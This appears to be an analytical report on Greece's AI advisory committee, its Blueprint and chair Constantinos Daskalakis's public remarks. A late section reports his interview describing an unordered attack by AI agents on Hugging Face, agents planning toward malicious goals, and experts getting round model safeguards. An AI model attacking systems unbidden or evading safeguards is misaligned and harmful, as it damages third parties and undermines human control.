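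Greece had to pass a law implementing the EU AI Act with or without the committee. The Blueprint notes that the Act requires a supervisory authority and calls for regulatory sandboxes. The committee could therefore influence only the choices that the EU left open, such as whether to create a new authority or use existing regulators, and how much protection to give companies that test AI outside a sandbox. The bill, *Μέτρα εφαρμογής του Κανονισμού (ΕΕ) 2024/1689*, has a chapter on national authorities and amends the Greek AI law of 2022.

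### Who runs AI policy

The OECD calls the Blueprint a "foundational document" and the first phase of establishing a national AI strategy. This description is fair and more modest than "national plan", the term the Prime Minister's Office used in its summary of the London workshop. It does not specify what the full strategy is. The July 2025 decision requires the new secretariat to monitor a "National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence" but does not identify the document.

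According to the OECD, the Ministry of Digital Governance is at the centre of AI policy. A committee of ministers oversees the strategy politically, and a supervising committee in the ministry handles the daily work. The national bioethics commission and the advisory board of AI Politeia, a laboratory at the Demokritos research centre, advise on carrying out the strategy.

The OECD presents several of these arrangements as part of the Blueprint, but the Blueprint's English edition doesn't mention the committee of ministers or AI Politeia. That edition also recommends a strategy officer in the Prime Minister's Office, a post the OECD leaves out. The OECD seems to have combined the committee's advice with the government's own plans. If so, the government was already planning to run AI policy from the ministry soon after the committee had advised it to put strategy closer to the Prime Minister.

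The ministry's wider record is respectable. In March 2026 it announced that Greece had scored above the OECD average for digital government for the first time, in *Η Ελλάδα εδραιώνεται στον πυρήνα των ψηφιακά ώριμων κρατών του ΟΟΣΑ* (2026). Greece ranked 14th of 36 countries, scoring 0.71 against an average of 0.70. The index covers digital government in general, so the score is not a result of the Blueprint.

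### How the Blueprint treats risk

The Blueprint's introduction names three main dangers: worse inequality, social fractures and the erosion of democracy. The committee discusses disinformation in the most detail, proposing rules for AI-generated content, research on detecting fakes and more technical expertise for the broadcasting regulator. It also sees benefits for democracy, such as using AI to summarise large public consultations.

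The Blueprint gives two very different impressions of how AI will affect jobs. Daskalakis and colleagues write that AI will affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and that about half of those may face lower demand, lower wages or losses. That would be around 30% of all jobs. Elsewhere they cite a Google study in which 6% of Greek jobs may face partial or full displacement and 62% stand to benefit. The figures measure different things, but the committee does not reconcile them, which leaves it unclear how worried workers should be. The committee mainly recommends retraining, with incentives for workers and employers.

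An appendix for public bodies is more practical. In it, the committee tells them to ask first whether a project needs AI, test for discrimination, protect systems against tampering and make sure trained staff can override automated decisions. This is sound advice, but some ideas in the main chapters are riskier. The committee suggests that AI could help make prison sentences more uniform by automating their calculation, and that schools could use it to monitor pupils' mental health. It warns about bias and privacy in both chapters, but it also wants simpler compliance rules for such tools in schools.

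The Blueprint does not discuss whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems or use AI to cause a catastrophe, for instance by developing a biological weapon. The closest passages are about human oversight, cybersecurity and fallback plans for individual systems. The word "existential" appears twice, both times about Greece's need to keep up with AI and benefit from it.

A short section on these dangers, covering what Greece should prepare for or argue for in the EU, would have been well within the committee's mandate. Its tasks under the founding decision included helping to deal with the consequences of very fast progress in AI, and the Blueprint itself stresses how quickly the technology is moving. Still, Greece has some excuse for leaving these dangers to larger powers, since it is a small country that mostly uses other people's models.

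### Criticism and the committee's present status

In a question to the ministry in May 2026, Parasyris criticized the results, writing in the title that surveys ranked Greece among the last countries on AI and productivity. The ministry replied that people often confuse personal use of AI with its use by companies and the state. Citing Eurostat figures for 2025, it said Greeks were among the leaders in the EU in familiarity with generative AI, while adoption by companies and the state depended largely on the structure of the economy and public infrastructure.

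The distinction is reasonable, but the answer gives no figure for companies, which was the weak point. Spreading AI through ordinary Greek businesses was one of the Blueprint's main aims. The committee had proposed advisory services for small companies, including a shared "Chief AI Officer" for those that could not afford their own. The ministry did not mention this proposal, the committee or the Blueprint in its answer.

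The committee has no end date, but it is unclear whether it still meets or whether Daskalakis still chairs it. It is not among the bodies that the OECD expects will advise on carrying out the strategy. Since July 2025 the Special Secretariat for AI and Data Governance has also been responsible for representing Greece in European AI policy, which overlaps with the committee's task of promoting national positions. This is consistent with the committee having finished its main work when it delivered the Blueprint, but Mitsotakis may still ask its members for advice in private.

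## How Daskalakis has explained the committee's purpose

Daskalakis seems to have said very little in public about the committee's purpose or its independence from the government, though Mitsotakis explained its purpose several times. Daskalakis has spoken much more often about AI itself and Greece's prospects, in talks and interviews from 2018 to 2026 that show how he thinks about the questions Mitsotakis put to the committee. The Blueprint is a poor guide to his personal views because the members wrote it together.

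### Before the committee

In May 2018 Daskalakis told a summit in Athens that Greeks needed to become technologically literate and learn about algorithms and AI, according to Protothema's *Greek MIT professor says country must get ready for Artificial Intelligence*. He added that the country had to overcome its many economic and social dysfunctions.

Four and a half years before ChatGPT came out, Daskalakis said that AI "is coming, but has not arrived yet" and that people should be "a bit more grounded" in their expectations. His examples of success were online auctions, Uber and platforms where people meet or exchange information, all of which do well by matching supply with demand. He advised Greeks who wanted to found a start-up to find a problem and solve it efficiently.

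Daskalakis warned that a self-driving car could misread an image and kill someone, and that ethical judgements are hard to turn into code. He said people could manipulate algorithms for political ends or generate fake news, and that algorithms could reproduce racist and sexist stereotypes. He also worried about the covert use of personal data. But he dismissed talk of a "war between humans and machines" and said that reality would be more complicated. He argued that everyone had to discuss these problems now to keep the future from becoming "dystopic".

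Daskalakis made a related argument in a January 2020 lecture at the Eugenides Foundation in Athens. *MIT Professor Constantinos Daskalakis* (Stamoulou, 2020) reports his view that a responsible citizen today has to know how computers work.

In both talks, Daskalakis gave ordinary people a large role, on the grounds that those who understand the technology can have a say in it. The committee he went on to chair apparently held no public consultation, which left them a much smaller role.

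### The committee's working year

Daskalakis's personal statements about the committee are hardest to find for the most important period, from its launch in October 2023 to the presentation of the Blueprint in November 2024. Some may well exist in Greek interviews or conference recordings, but Naftemporiki's report on the presentation does not quote him and attributes the explanations to the members as a group. The aims they discussed with Mitsotakis included a more efficient public sector, education and health services tailored to each student or patient, better civil protection, public debate protected from disinformation, and stronger national defence.

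Other members, Drakopoulos and Stavropoulos among them, did discuss the committee in public.

An adviser to a prime minister has good reason to be discreet, because frank advice is easier to give in private. But the government never had to reply to the Blueprint. If the chair had said publicly which proposals mattered most, outsiders could have measured the government against those priorities.

### The conversation with Mitsotakis in July 2025

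Daskalakis talked with Mitsotakis in front of an audience at the Greeks in AI conference in Athens on 18 July 2025. ANA-MPA, the Greek national news agency, calls him the committee's chairman in *'Greeks at AI': PM Mitsotakis discusses AI uses in public admin* (2025). Protothema's *Mitsotakis: We need to see how AI can make governance better* gives a longer account.

The setting was a friendly one. Archimedes, the research unit of Daskalakis and Sellis, co-organised the conference, and Sellis moderated a panel on strategy for Greek AI. One of the conference's aims was to slow the brain drain, according to Athena Research Center's *Greeks in AI 2025 with the Contribution of the Archimedes Unit* (2025). (The center dates the event to 19 and 20 July and does not mention the conversation, which may have been an opening event the evening before.)

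Neither press report quotes a single question from Daskalakis. It is therefore unclear whether he asked about the flagship programmes or pressed Mitsotakis for dates. Protothema's headline advertises a video, which would be the place to check. The reports give only Mitsotakis's side:

| Subject | What Mitsotakis said |
|---|---|
| Public services | A first pilot in the land registry showed how much AI can raise productivity when people use it smartly |
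| Start-ups | Greek AI companies have "great momentum" and can grow beyond the Greek market; rules should be flexible in some areas and strict in others, such as the mental health of children and teenagers |
| Health | Very important things could happen in this sector |
| Civil protection | The state already has basic tools that predict how a fire will develop |
| Defence | Greece will spend €28 billion over 12 years, and some of the value should be Greek |
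| Education | The government is looking at pilots with foreign companies on digital tutoring, including help for pupils preparing for university entrance exams |
| Jobs | Earlier fears about technology proved wrong, but this time capital might gain at the expense of labour, which raises questions about social security |
| Fake videos | Greece will follow Denmark in protecting people's images; by the next election, in two years, confusion over what is real could cause great turmoil |

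The answers on the land registry and on fires are the most concrete, although neither report gives figures for them. There had been some progress on fires since October 2023, when Mitsotakis could point only to a pilot project on Mount Penteli.

His list of fields is close to the one from the presentation of the Blueprint, but he had already named health, the armed forces and civil protection at the committee's first meeting, before it had advised him on anything. The similarity therefore doesn't show that he followed the committee's advice.

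Mitsotakis was least sure about jobs, which he still treated as an open question after the Blueprint. He was firmer about fake videos, though partly for partisan reasons. He described the danger to elections as if it were a danger to his side, saying the confusion would benefit "those who don't see things the way we do".

Two days earlier he had signed the decision creating the Special Secretariat for AI and Data Governance, which only partly followed the committee's advice. Neither report mentions this, though it was an obvious subject for the two men to discuss.

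### The talks of June 2026

Daskalakis made his clearest public statements about Greece's prospects in June 2026, at an event that the German-Hellenic Chamber of Industry and Commerce held after its annual general assembly. Reporter.gr covered the event on 17 June. In a discussion with Ilja Nothnagel, a member of the Chamber's board, he said that Greece had made significant progress in digitising citizens' dealings with the state. According to Naftemporiki's *MIT's Daskalakis urges Greece to move beyond digitization and embrace AI*, he thought the next challenge was to build "smart" public services, which would use data and AI to coordinate public agencies and serve people faster.

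Daskalakis described a smart service as one in which agencies would work together. A service that is only digitised may let someone submit a form online while the offices behind it still work separately.

He also wanted Greece to have a strong AI research community. The country has skilled people and a solid scientific base, he said, but it needs targeted policies and substantial investment to produce globally competitive research. He saw room to work with Germany, especially in robotics and biotechnology. He was optimistic about jobs and argued that human creativity would become more valuable because AI can extend what people do without replacing their creative thinking.

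He had been more guarded a week earlier at the Upfront Initiative, an annual event at the Athens Conservatory. LiFO, the magazine that co-organises the event, headlined its 10 June report with his warning that AI could make people "more foolish" if they surrendered to it. Euro2day's *Daskalakis: What Changes Will Artificial Intelligence Bring to the Workplace?* reports that he expected AI to raise productivity significantly and take over many repetitive tasks, putting jobs without a creative or human element at risk. He saw large companies that absorb the technology well and companies that understand their customers as the likely winners.

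He then said that everyone needs access to AI, or society and the economy will move at "two speeds". Preventing this, he said, depends on policy and on strategic investment by governments and businesses. He argued that universities should do the fundamental research that feeds innovation, rather than try to match the big technology companies in the size of their models. He hoped to see significant discoveries about the natural world within a decade.

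Much of this overlaps with the Blueprint, which also recommends better use of public data and more support for research. But the Naftemporiki and Euro2day articles introduce Daskalakis only as an MIT professor. They do not mention the committee, his advice to the Prime Minister on these subjects, or how much of that advice the government had followed.

### What he has said about AI risk

Daskalakis discussed the dangers of AI at much greater length in September 2026, in an interview with Alekos Lidorikis of ANA-MPA. Several researchers had just resigned, and leading technology executives had issued public warnings.

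Typosthes's *Πραγματικός ήδη ο κίνδυνος για απρόβλεπτη συμπεριφορά της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026) says that Daskalakis "served as" the committee's chair, and Skai's *Ο πραγματικός κίνδυνος από την απρόβλεπτη Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) calls him the former chair. Both rely on the same interview, so they count as one piece of evidence, and neither gives a date. This evidence suggests that he gave up the post, or that the committee ended, after July 2025.

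Daskalakis told Lidorikis that the risk of losing control of an AI system is "still hypothetical", but unpredictable or unwanted behaviour is "already real". He attributed this behaviour to how developers train large neural networks, which are extremely capable and complicated. He did not think anyone would ever have a method to certify that large language models are reliable.

HuffPost Greece reversed Daskalakis's view in its headline, which has him saying that the danger of humans losing control of AI is real and not hypothetical.

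According to Daskalakis, how dangerous a model is depends on how it is used. If someone asks it to search the academic literature, it may invent sources, but the harm is small and the user can check them. If someone asks it how to design a biological weapon, safeguards have to stop it from answering. Most models have these safeguards, but experts can get around them, especially in open models, which anyone can download.

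AI agents worry him more because they write and run code on their own. He said the situation could become uncontrollable unless agents run in strictly isolated environments, off the internet. He cited the recent attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

That example blurs his distinction between the two risks, because an attack that nobody ordered is both unwanted behaviour and a limited loss of control. He may have meant only that a complete and lasting loss of control is still hypothetical.

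Sofokleousin's *Ο πραγματικός κίνδυνος της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026) summarises other parts of the interview. Models have learned from strategists such as Sun Tzu and Machiavelli as well as from computer code, so groups of agents could make complicated plans to pursue goals that are malicious or that users misunderstand. Cyberattacks are an immediate danger. A slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic would not be enough because powerful open models are already available, so defences have to improve.

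His views on regulation are harder to establish. A summary on HuffPost Greece's page lists regulatory frameworks among the things he considers necessary, but this is weak evidence because the summary was generated automatically and appears under a mistaken headline.

Daskalakis's emphasis has clearly changed since 2018. Unreliability already worried him then, but his example was a car that misreads an image. By 2026 he was talking about agents that plan together and break into other systems, though he still treats the most extreme outcome as hypothetical. The Blueprint leaves such dangers out, so it is impossible to tell whether he changed his mind after 2024 or already had these concerns and kept them out of a joint text.

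### The argument behind the statements

Across these talks, Daskalakis argues that AI is powerful, that it is arriving whatever Greece does, and that nobody can make it fully reliable. The good or harm it does therefore depends, he says, on how people use it, so citizens have to understand it and governments have to guide investment and access. He argues that Greece cannot compete with the largest companies on scale but has talent and good science, so it should fund fundamental research and use AI to improve the state.

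The weakest part of Daskalakis's argument is the step from Greek talent to benefits for Greece. In the June coverage he names no sum and does not explain why researchers would stay once Greece had trained them. He left Athens for Berkeley and then MIT. Scientists also usually publish fundamental research, so a company in California can use a discovery from Athens as easily as a Greek company can. The best reply is that researchers train students and help found companies, and that some of those students and companies stay nearby. This is plausible, but the case for public spending depends on how many stay, and he gives no estimate.

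The smart services he asked for in June are also in tension with his view in September that nobody will ever certify language models as reliable. His own point about use partly resolves this, because an official can check a letter that a model has drafted, much as a scholar can check a reference. But a system that passes data between agencies and changes people's records by itself is closer to the agents he wants to isolate, and it would be of little use in isolation. Greece would have to decide which of these tasks a model may do alone, and Daskalakis does not appear to have said publicly which ones he would allow.
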